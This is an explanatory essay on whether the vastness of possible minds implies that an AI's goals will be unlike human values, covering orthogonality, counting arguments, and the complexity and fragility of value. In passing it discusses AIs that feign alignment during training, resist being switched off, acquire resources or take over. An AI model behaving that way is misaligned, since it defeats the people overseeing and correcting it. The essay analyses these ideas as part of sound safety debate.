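# The vastness of mind space: what the range of possible minds says about the goals of AI

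## The argument and the ideas it uses

Mind space is the set of all possible minds. It includes every possible human mind, the minds of other animals, and every artificial mind that someone could in principle build. Writers on artificial intelligence often use the idea to warn against assuming that a thinking machine would resemble a person. The Alignment Forum's *Mind Design Space* (2009), a wiki entry on a website for AI safety research, gives the usual reason. A stranger in the street almost certainly feels anger and sadness, can see and hear, and speaks a language. Humans have those traits because of the conditions their ancestors evolved in, and an alien or an AI may have none of them.

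According to a well-known argument, human minds are a tiny part of all possible minds, so an AI's values are unlikely to be anything like human values. Most of the disagreement is about what could connect a claim about how many kinds of mind there could be to a claim about the goals one particular machine will probably have.

### The argument, premise by premise

Its defenders seldom write it out as a proof. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the case for AI catastrophe, with premises and a conclusion, Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, replied that people's actual reasons were a gradual update on many lines of evidence. A list of premises is still useful for finding the point at which people part ways:

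1. The space of possible minds is vast.
2. Minds with human-like values fill a tiny part of that space.
3. An AI's goals are, in the relevant respect, like a pick from that space.
4. Therefore an AI's values will probably not be human-like.

The dispute is over the third premise, because the first two could both be true and the conclusion still false. For example, there are a huge number of ways to arrange a heap of car parts, and almost none of them makes a working car, yet factories routinely build working cars. Carlsmith (2023) uses this example in *Scheming AIs* to show that strong selection, in this case by engineers, can produce even a very rare arrangement.

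AI developers do not choose goals at random, so "like a pick" must mean that the process that gives an AI its goals favours human-like values no more than their small share of the space would suggest. People usually defend this as a default assumption. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong by an author sceptical of such reasoning, sets out this version of the argument. A superintelligent AI will end up somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, and the goals compatible with human survival take up a tiny part of it. Without a good reason to think that training selects strongly for human-friendly goals, the AI will more likely end up elsewhere in the space. This version is only as strong as the case that no such reason exists.

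The LessWrong version also changes the target. Goals compatible with human survival are a wider class than human-like goals. For example, an AI that wanted only to answer its current question and then stop would have very unhuman values but might do no harm. The *target region* is the set of minds whose goals humans could accept, and showing that human-like values are rare does not by itself show that this region is small. The oddity of human brains does not settle the second premise either, since a machine built nothing like a brain might still care about some of the same things humans do.

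### Where the argument comes from

The idea of a space of minds is older than the argument. In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published a paper on the structure of that space. Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman wanted researchers to chart the many differences between systems rather than look for one boundary between things with minds and things without. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, gave the picture most later writers have in mind, in which all of humanity is a tiny dot on a map of possible designs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described human minds as a small, tight cluster and paired this picture with a thesis about intelligence and goals. From 2022 much of the debate shifted to a narrower version of the argument. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022),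 in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compared only AIs that would do well in training. He argued that more of them would be pretending than sincere, because an AI can pretend in the service of almost any long-term goal. Carlsmith examined this reasoning at length, calling it the "counting argument", and observed that it mirrors the older worry about a narrow target in the space of goals but also takes account of selection by training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, rejected both the narrower argument and the kind of reasoning behind it.

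### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom gives filing a tax return as an example of a goal that isn't final, since many people aim to do it only to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. The argument is about final goals. Two AIs might both try to acquire money or computing power while having entirely different final goals.

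Bostrom asks the reader to imagine an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The example illustrates the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine would therefore not have to see the counting as pointless, though many people feel that it would. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and someone can be very good at all of these while pursuing a silly goal. He allows for some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be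 stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gives the argument limited support. If it is true, we can't assume that intelligence alone will lead a machine to adopt human values, so the range of candidate goals stays wide. But the thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human interests. Estimating how often each combination will occur requires some ideas from probability.

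### How many, and how much each one counts

Suppose Bob went out to dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is ten in eleven, or about 91%. If both cuisines are equally likely, it is 50%. If Bob's friends know that he picks Mexican food nine times out of ten, it is 10%. The answer depends on the probability assigned to each restaurant, even though the number of restaurants stays the same.

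The example adapts one from Carlsmith, who uses it to explain why he hesitates to go straight from "more possible AIs of this kind" to "probably an AI of this kind". He still thinks the count has some value, because more Chinese restaurants would mean more variation in quality, which could affect where Bob goes.

A *weighting*, or measure, is a rule for how much each part of a space counts. If the weights add up to one, the weighting is a *probability distribution*. A *uniform* weighting treats things alike, but treating all restaurants alike gives a different result from treating the two cuisines alike, so the word "uniform" means little until someone has said which things count as equal. A *prior* is the distribution a person holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. In Bob's case, someone who has not yet heard from his friends might start with the 50% or the 91%.

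A weighting is even more necessary for minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. If he is right, nobody can calculate the share of minds that are human-like by dividing one count by another, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, so the share is defined only relative to some weighting.

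### A toy example

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an online encyclopedia entry, supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices. One choice allows two minds, and each further choice doubles the number, so *n* choices allow 2^*n* minds.

Now suppose that human-like values require particular answers to *k* of these choices and leave the others free. The free choices number *n* − *k*, so there are 2^(*n* − *k*) minds with human-like values. Their fraction of the whole is

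2^(*n* − *k*) ÷ 2^*n* = 2^−*k*.

The *n* has cancelled. With *k* = 20 the result looks like this:

| Design choices (*n*) | Possible minds | Minds with human-like values | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | about 10^295 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2^1,000,000,000 | 2^999,999,980 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

So the vastness of mind space gives the argument most of its intuitive pull but doesn't itself affect the fraction of minds with human-like values. A bigger space has more strange minds and, in the same proportion, more human-like ones. Size can matter only indirectly, if a richer space of designs also has more places where values could go wrong. If human-like values fixed one choice in every fifty, *k* would be 20 for a thousand choices and 20 million for a billion, and the fraction would shrink because there were more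 constraints. Widening the target raises the fraction by removing constraints. If a mind needed only five particular answers of the twenty for humans to find its goals acceptable, the fraction would rise from one in a million to one in 32.

The argument also depends on weighting every mind equally. One in a million is the fraction of minds that are human-like, and it is the probability of getting such a mind only if every mind is equally likely. That amounts to settling each of the twenty choices by a separate toss of a fair coin. Biased coins give very different probabilities, even though the space and the set of human-like minds stay the same. If each coin has a 90% chance of landing on the human answer, the chance of getting all twenty is about 12%. At 99% each, it is about 82%, and at 10% each, it is one in a hundred billion billion.

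The assumption that the tosses are independent matters just as much. Bostrom mentions that a digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail might inherit the motives of the person copied. The copying would then settle all twenty answers together, so the chance of human-like values would be roughly the chance that the copying worked.

*Conditioning* means updating a prior on evidence by discarding the possibilities that don't fit it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose someone inspects the machine and finds the human answer on fifteen of the twenty choices. Under the fair-coin weighting, the chance that it has all twenty rises from about one in a million to only one in 32, because with separate fair coins the first fifteen answers give no information about the last five. Someone who had thought it an even bet that a single cause set all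 twenty answers to the human ones would now be nearly certain that the last five are human too. An equal weighting over minds therefore includes a strong assumption about how little one part of a mind reveals about another, even though it can look like an admission of ignorance. This assumption matters for the newer counting arguments, which concern what else is probably true of an AI, conditional on its having behaved well in training.

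The toy example also helps explain *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest description of something in a chosen language. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Listing every answer for one particular mind takes *n* bits, and specifying the human-like region takes *k*. Hubinger links counting to simplicity by saying that the more models there are of a given kind, the fewer bits it takes to specify one of them. The shortest description can be much shorter than the full list, though. A brief phrase is enough to describe a mind that answers "yes" to all billion choices, while describing a mind with a billion patternless answers takes nearly the whole list. If each extra bit of description halves a mind's weight, the first gets vastly more weight than the second, even though each is a single mind. A different language could make different minds easy to describe.

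### The main positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what the size of mind space shows about the goals of real AI systems. The main positions are these:

- The size of mind space shows only that minds with very strange goals are possible.
- Human-like values depend on so many particular features that they are rare among possible minds, and an AI is therefore unlikely to have them by chance.
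- Minds cannot be counted in any neutral way, and the principle of indifference, the rule that gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, does not supply one.
- No single weighting is the correct one, but human-like values get a small share under nearly every reasonable choice.
- Goals should count for more the shorter their descriptions are.
- Developers aim at particular goals when they build an AI, so the proportions of the whole space are the wrong place to look.
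- Only goals that would lead an AI to behave well enough in training should count, and the question is how many of those are ones that humans would want.

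## The claim that minds with almost any goal are possible

Many critics of the larger argument accept the first and most cautious of these positions, which includes no prediction about what AIs will want. They disagree with its defenders about how much follows from it, and about whether the defenders go beyond it.

### All minds and some minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky calls "What will AIs be like?" a trick question. It makes sense to ask what humans are like, because they share one brain architecture. But "AI" refers to a far larger range of possibilities, and he compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

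Yudkowsky then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are at most about 2^trillion of them, and probably far fewer, since most strings of bits wouldn't describe a mind. Because one exception refutes a claim that all minds do something, such a claim has up to 2^trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does something has just as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

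Arbital repeats the point with its billion yes-or-no design choices and adds that people can still think about what most minds are like. Even if most minds have a property we dislike, an unusual design may lack it. For example, Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals would give an AI a reason to keep itself running. A designer who wants an AI that doesn't resist being switched off can accept his argument and look for an exception.

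To illustrate mind space, Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but he thinks this is because people judge differences on a scale set by other humans. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these. His footnote separating what is logically possible from what is easy to build applies here too. The comparison shows how narrow human experience of minds is, but not how likely an AI is to have any particular kind of mind.

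### What the number of minds can prove

The word "chances" suggests a lottery with 2^trillion tickets. If each of *N* minds independently had probability *p* of having some property, the probability that at least one of them had it would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each mind has a one-in-a-million chance of having some property, the chance that at least one of ten million minds has it is about 99.995%. With 2^trillion minds, the chance would be close to certain even for far rarer properties. But this calculation holds only if the property's probability is above zero and the minds are independent trials, and either assumption can fail.

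A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an example in which *p* is zero. The halting problem is the task of working out whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that predicts its own behaviour and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. So if minds are programs, "no mind can solve the halting problem" is true of all 2^trillion of them, and would still be true if there were more.

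The same commenter thought the argument worked for a property that depends on a single bit of a mind's specification, because flipping the bit produces a mind without the property. The argument is harder to make for higher-level properties. Nobody knows which bits to flip to get a brilliant scientist who doesn't care about suffering, and the size of the space doesn't show that any set of flips would work.

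Independence can also fail. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that some undiscovered law makes every superintelligent mind kind, and that unkind superintelligences are possible if there is no such law. She should then put the chance that they are possible at 70%, whether mind space contains a thousand minds or 2^trillion. Her uncertainty is about one fact that applies to all the minds, so counting them doesn't reduce it.

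Yudkowsky's wording allows for these cases, since he claims only that mind space contains a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property. He can therefore accept the halting problem as an exception. But someone who believes a truly intelligent mind must be moral can deny that an immoral superintelligence is logically consistent, and the number of possible minds doesn't refute that view.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the fullest statement of the modest reading by its proponents, largely concedes this. It includes a test in which a sceptic applies the same reasoning to minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. There are lots of possible minds, so presumably some believe this, but they might be weak, hampered by other defects or unlikely ever to occur. A sceptic could say the same of superintelligences that want paperclips. The entry concludes that the size of mind space supports, at best, an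 "Ultraweak" version of the orthogonality thesis.

Arbital has a better argument that doesn't depend on the size of mind space. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that produce more. If people can do this for pay, a machine could do it, and act on the answers, because its goal was to make paperclips. Arbital draws a weak and a strong thesis from this. The weak thesis is that some possible agent pursues a given goal, and the strong thesis is that such an agent need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. Both exclude impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once.

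The strong thesis is more controversial. According to Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. In a comment there, he called 99% confidence in orthogonality far too high if the thesis covers minds that use their computing power very efficiently. This doubt isn't reassuring, because the unstable goals might be the human-friendly ones.

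### What it does establish

If the paperclip argument works, it refutes the claim that any sufficiently smart AI must be kind, because a claim about all AIs is false if there is even one possible exception, however rare. The same reasoning counts against the claim that any AI will end up caring only about its own survival. According to Arbital, the thesis matters for policy because it implies that people could build a nice AI, but that if they tried and failed, the AI would not correct the mistake out of its own good nature.

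The modest reading is also a reason to distrust a common way of predicting what a mind would do. Yudkowsky thinks people usually decide what any mind would do by imagining themselves in its place. Someone who asks whether a machine would spend its life making paperclips looks for a reason to do so, finds none, and concludes that the machine would stop. This shows only what would motivate the person doing the imagining. Bostrom borrows another of Yudkowsky's examples, the old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive.

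Pessimists make the same mistake if they assume that an AI would resent its makers or want to rule them because a person in its position might.

### The structure of mind space

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent*, distinguished *design space*, the possible designs for systems that behave, from *niche space*, the possible sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He wanted researchers to study how the two relate. He expected no single right design for an intelligent agent, because many designs can succeed in different ways, as the variety of animals shows. His account is more complicated than the picture of humanity as a dot in a huge sphere, which makes mind space look smooth and featureless.

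Sloman also expected both spaces to have sharp breaks. A system can get faster in small steps, but gaining the ability to represent several possible actions and compare them before acting is a change in kind. What he calls a purely reactive system lacks this ability. Each of its responses happens as soon as something triggers it, unless another reaction blocks it. Sloman suggests that insects may be like this. This matters for the argument about goals because it is unclear what a purely reactive system could want for its own sake, if it wants anything. Yampolskiy likewise allows for minds with no final goals, so counting possible minds is not a way to count possible goals.

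The space of possible minds can include minds that nobody has a way to reach from here. Sloman suspected that no change of environment could turn a frog's egg into a giraffe, though he left open whether evolution could get from one animal to the other over many generations. He also thought it might be physically impossible to assemble a working adult brain directly, even if someone could grow one.

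Yampolskiy's approach is more mathematical. He counts as a mind any program that would show intelligence in a suitable environment. To prove his claim that there are infinitely many minds, he starts with one whose favourite number is *N*, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1. Repeating this endlessly produces a new mind each time. The set is still *countable*, meaning that the minds could all go on one numbered list, because every program is a string of binary digits and so corresponds to a whole number.

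The proof is valid if one different fact is enough to make a different mind, but it shows very little about goals. Every mind in the series could want the same things for their own sake. If the series started with a simulation of a human, it would contain infinitely many minds with human values. So the infinity of minds doesn't by itself show that strange goals exist, let alone that they are common.

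Yampolskiy imagines listing minds by going through the whole numbers one at a time and keeping those that encode a mind. But Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and being intelligent looks like such a property. He suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on each check, which makes the procedure workable but could leave out minds that are slow to show any intelligence.

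Checking the claim also requires deciding what counts as a mind. A commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* asked Yudkowsky what he meant by the word, and thought it might be doing more harm than good. The essay treats minds as processes that steer towards outcomes. It includes human brains, excludes natural selection, and leaves AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, as a doubtful case. Sloman doubted that a single boundary separates minds from other things, so he would not have expected a clean answer.

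A vague boundary between minds and non-minds does little to weaken the claim that some mind has a certain goal, provided that the example is clearly a mind. It weakens claims about all minds more, because people can protect those claims by refusing to call the exceptions minds, as Yudkowsky complains he has seen people do. It would be a serious problem for any claim about what *most* minds want, since adding or removing a large class of borderline cases could change the answer.

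How similar two minds are depends on which features are compared. Yudkowsky suggests that two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, and points out that plants and animals share a molecular machine called ATP synthase. The commenter Phil Goetz replied that every English document contains the word "the", which doesn't make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu. Bostrom says only that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are close in neural architecture, and notes that differences which look small can have profound effects on how a brain works. Two minds with very different machinery could also want similar things.

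### The charge of sliding from "possible" to "probable"

Several critics accept that strange minds are possible but object that writers then treat them as likely. This confusion comes partly from the standard wording of the orthogonality thesis. As Jessica Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, "could in principle be combined" may mean only that an agent with a given intelligence and goal exists in the mathematical sense, while some combinations are far more likely than others. The thesis's name adds to the confusion, since "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics.

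*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that unfriendly AI is possible from two stronger claims: that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so friendly AI is extremely unlikely. The post describes confusion between these claims as a *motte and bailey*, in which people make a bold claim and retreat to an easily defended one when challenged. It offers only weak evidence of how readers understand the orthogonality thesis. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, but in a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility.

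Its examples from published work are more telling. One paper on preparing for global catastrophes described the goals of a superintelligence as "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom's article in support. Bostrom doesn't argue for that in the article, so the error was introduced in the citing paper. The example of the AI safety educator Robert Miles is weaker, because he openly relies on the same default assumption as the LessWrong version of the argument, and a reader can judge that assumption separately.

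In *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), Gyges makes a blunter version of the charge. Gyges accepts the basic orthogonality thesis as roughly correct but argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have always relied on a stronger claim, that building an AI is in effect a random draw from a vast space. When challenged, Gyges writes, they retreat to saying only that dangerous AI is possible.

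The texts that set out the modest reading don't support this. Gyges admits that the 2008 essay never explicitly asserts a random draw. Also cited as evidence is Arbital's remark that, in a space of minds a million bits wide, a claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. But that remark is about which minds exist in the space, and the same entry says that orthogonality implies nothing about which AIs researchers would want to build. In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, an archived exchange, Yudkowsky distinguishes agents that may exist in "math-space" from most of the AIs that would exist in the long run. MIRI's summary of the danger also includes the qualifier "in principle" and lists orthogonality as one of three sources of risk.

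Other passages claim more than possibility. A 2013 MIRI document states the possibility thesis alongside a remark about what a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. Bostrom also remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Orthogonality doesn't support that claim, which is about what is practical rather than what is possible.

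People sometimes call a thing "vanishingly unlikely" because they think it is extremely hard to do, and Yudkowsky and Soares could believe this about aligning an AI without comparing the sizes of spaces. Gyges is therefore too quick to take the phrase as proof of a counting argument, on the ground that it makes sense only as such a comparison. A writer who believes that strange minds are both possible and likely makes a mistake only if their being possible is the writer's whole reason for thinking them likely. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post complained that Yudkowsky made this mistake in a passage that lists orthogonality among the reasons to worry about AI. Another replied that the passage immediately goes on to give "further reasons" why the problem might be hard, and the first reader admitted missing them.

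## The claim that human-like values are rare among possible minds

Most of these further reasons concern human values themselves. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists two of them, the complexity of value and the fragility of value, alongside orthogonality. It also plainly states the probabilistic argument, using the idea of a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. A superintelligence with a utility function would steer towards the highest-scoring outcome it could reach. According to MIRI, if that function were randomly generated, the superintelligence would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because a random function is unlikely to favour a varied civilisation of conscious beings leading interesting lives.

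The claim is easy to prove on one reading of "random". Suppose each possible arrangement of the galaxy's matter gets a score drawn separately from the same range of numbers. Each arrangement is then equally likely to score highest, so the chance that the highest-scoring one is worthwhile equals the share of arrangements that are worthwhile. That share is close to zero, because nearly all arrangements are a formless jumble.

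How rare human-like values are depends on the set of utility functions being sampled. If every function either rewarded or punished happiness, friendship and knowledge, with a separate coin toss deciding each, one function in eight would reward all three. MIRI's claim therefore needs a reason to think that human values can't be specified by a few simple choices like these. The claim also describes only what a machine with random goals would do, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has objected that nobody builds a random mind.

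### Complexity of value

MIRI's complexity thesis is that even idealised human preferences have high *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning that their shortest description in a programming language is long. Idealised preferences are what people would want after examining their own values and resolving the conflicts between them.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. One activity often serves several of these at once, but the items don't seem to reduce to each other. Someone who learned that a friendship was fake would usually feel a loss, even if it had made them as happy as a real one would have. Many items also lack a simple definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless imitations. The article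 concludes that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of Python.

Arbital admits that we can't be certain of this without settling some questions about the nature of morality. Someone who thinks happiness is the only thing worth having for its own sake will expect a much shorter program, although they would still have to define happiness.

Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. A machine that expects a dropped ball to rise will soon find out that it is mistaken, so very different intelligent machines should end up with similar beliefs about balls. Nothing comparable corrects a machine that wants the wrong thing. If he is right, a designer can leave an AI to work out most of its beliefs, however complicated, but the information about what to value has to come from another source.

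Complexity is not enough for the argument, however. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes directly from the high complexity of human values that a random AI is highly unlikely to maximise them. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even a paperclip goal has too many details for programmers to specify in advance. They would have to decide, for example, how thin the wire can be and whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts. If a goal takes only 100 bits to specify and each bit is a fair coin toss, the chance of getting exactly that goal is about 1 in 10^30, so paperclip maximisers are very rare too.

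The rarity of one exact goal doesn't matter much if the goals around it are nearly as good. Someone who throws a dart at a lawn will probably hit grass, even though they have almost no chance of hitting a particular blade.

### Fragility of value

The fragility thesis is a claim about those surrounding goals. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has almost all of human morality but lacks the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

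Two more of his examples work the same way. A mind might value the feelings humans enjoy but not the events those feelings are about, and so feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Or it might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure the last case is possible.

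Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) and MIRI both compare this to dialling a phone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to Yudkowsky. Ninety numbers differ from his in exactly one digit, and all of them are wrong numbers. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* records that he has used the same analogy for chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours but who do no abstract science.

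In MIRI's version of the boredom example, an alien species shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom, so it spends most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. The thesis therefore covers some cases where a value is present at the wrong strength, as well as those where it is missing.

Yudkowsky uses the trade-off between exploring and exploiting to answer the objection that any successful mind would have boredom because it is useful. An efficient agent tries new things while that is likely to turn up something better, then repeats the best option it has found. For example, a tourist with one evening left in town has a good reason to go back to the best restaurant so far. In a changing world, a machine might never stop exploring, but it would explore only what affected its goal, whereas humans also want novelty for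 its own sake.

These examples show that some near misses would be terrible. The best general argument Carlsmith has found for expecting this of near misses is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Exam marks are a decent guide to understanding among ordinary students, who raise their marks mainly by studying. But if someone searched through every possible way to get a high mark, stealing the answers would probably work better than understanding the subject. Similarly, a slightly wrong utility function may closely match the right one in familiar situations. A superintelligence would search far beyond those situations, and if the two functions no longer matched there, the outcome it ranked highest would be no better by human standards than a random one.

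How much value this destroys depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an AI scores each outcome by its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. An outcome with score *t* then has an expected true value of *t*/2, so searching harder for high scores still tends to find better outcomes. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the top scores are almost entirely error, and the expected true value falls back towards the average. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

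### How complexity and fragility combine

In the earlier toy example, human-like values required *k* particular answers, and a fair coin flip decided whether a mind had each one. The table shows how the share of acceptable minds changes if humans can accept some wrong answers.

| Answers required (*k*) | None wrong | Up to 10% wrong | Up to 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 48 |
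| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | about 1 in 10^161 | about 1 in 10^58 |

With 20 answers, the argument depends heavily on fragility. If humans could live with any five mistakes, about 2% of minds would be acceptable, and the argument would be much weaker. With 1,000 answers, even a generous allowance for mistakes barely increases the share of acceptable minds, because a random mind gets about half the answers wrong. So if values are extremely complex and every detail counts equally, the argument barely depends on fragility.

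But the details probably don't count equally. Yudkowsky writes that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, though not every one would. Suppose three features are essential and everything else can vary freely. If each were a single yes-or-no setting, one mind in eight would have all three. If each took 100 bits to specify, the share would be about 1 in 10^90. The two theses support each other here, since fragility makes certain features essential and complexity makes a random mind very unlikely to have any of them.

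All of these figures assume separate fair coins, and the objections below would matter much more if the coins were biased or linked.

### A short recipe for human values

Babies have no views on justice, but they grow into adults with complicated values because they start with some evolved drives and learn from the people around them. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte for the whole body, so the part that matters for values might be quite short. If a short recipe does produce human values, they are also less like independent coin flips, because getting the recipe right would settle many of them together.

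Defenders can reply that Kolmogorov complexity already accounts for this. The shortest program that specifies human values may well be a recipe, and they claim that even the shortest one is long. The recipe would also have to include the right kind of upbringing, because the same drives can lead to different values in a different environment.

A shorter description of human-like values would make them less rare, but not enough to matter in practice if fair coin flips set every bit. Shortening the description from a million bits to a thousand raises the chance of an exact match from about 1 in 10^301,030 to about 1 in 10^301. The shorter description matters far more if some real process supplies the information in it, as learning from humans might.

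MIRI's own proposal depends on something similar. Under *indirect normativity*, an AI decides what to do by studying people and working out what they would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. Its goal doesn't need to list everything on Frankena's list, because that information is already in human brains. MIRI presents this as the way to deal with both complexity and fragility, and suggests that small differences between well-meaning programmers might then matter little. Specifying the right thing for the AI to work out could still be hard, because what people want is different from what they say they want and from what a clever machine could persuade them to want. But such a goal could be far simpler than the values it refers to.

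### The width of the target region

The target region may include AIs with values very unlike human ones, if their goals are modest or they let people correct them and switch them off.

The usual reply is that an indifferent AI isn't safe. MIRI argues that most final goals give an AI a reason to acquire matter and energy, and people are made of matter it could use for something else. This is a serious problem if more resources would always serve the AI's goal better, but the danger is less clear if the goal is easy to satisfy or soon expires. An AI whose only goal is to win today's chess game has little use for vast resources, though it might seek extra computing power to make sure of winning. The claim about "most final goals" is also a claim about proportions, so it needs a weighting just as much as the argument it is meant to defend.

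Deference is more promising. In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts two projects. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humans would want on reflection, so that it is safe without human control. The second is to build an AI that doesn't want exactly that but still doesn't take over, despite having an incentive to. He evidently doesn't expect the second kind of AI to be common by default.

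Reliable deference doesn't have to be common among possible minds to change the calculation. Suppose that full human values require particular answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and reliable deference requires only 50. Deferential minds would still be rare, at about one in a quadrillion, but they would outnumber minds with full human values by a factor of roughly 10^286. The size of the target region depends mostly on the simplest way for a mind to be acceptable, which may have very little to do with the complexity of human values.

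This objection changes what is being counted, but human-like values remain just as rare. It is also compatible with *Value is Fragile*, because human goals still shape the future if an AI defers to people.

Yudkowsky writes that he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings pursuing objectives he could never understand. But he thinks most alien goals would produce something much duller, and that the wish for a varied and surprising future is itself a human value that most minds wouldn't have.

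Some human-like minds are also outside the target region. Carlsmith mentions Stalin as someone few people would trust with the whole future. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter points out that hostility to outsiders is also an evolved human value, and that most participants would prefer to lose it.

### How much value a near miss keeps

Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways for values to differ slightly from ours. Most of them delete a whole component of human values. An AI could instead have every component but care slightly too much about beauty and slightly too little about knowledge, and it is much less obvious that this would ruin the future.

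The phone number has a similar weakness as an analogy. Neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people because phone companies assign them that way, whereas a letter with one spelling mistake in the address usually arrives. Yudkowsky has also claimed that mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would make the value produced fall off rapidly. That is plausible for random changes to a computer program, where one wrong bit can change what the whole program does. But a mind that learned about happiness from examples might make quite different mistakes, so how much value a small error destroys depends on how the error arose.

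Carlsmith objects that the argument for fragility seems to apply to people as well. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the same bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. Yudkowsky presents such futures as worthless. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that moral theories mostly agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity, but disagree about extreme ones. A utilitarian who followed the theory far enough might fill the universe with rats on heroin. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, most people would have to regard each other as something like paperclip maximisers.

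A defender could answer that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But he thinks that many people, given a superintelligence's power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, either value is less fragile than the general argument implies, or humans differ from each other mainly in ways that do little harm. Yudkowsky can accept the second option, because he claims only that certain differences are fatal. He would then need to show that an AI's differences would be among them.

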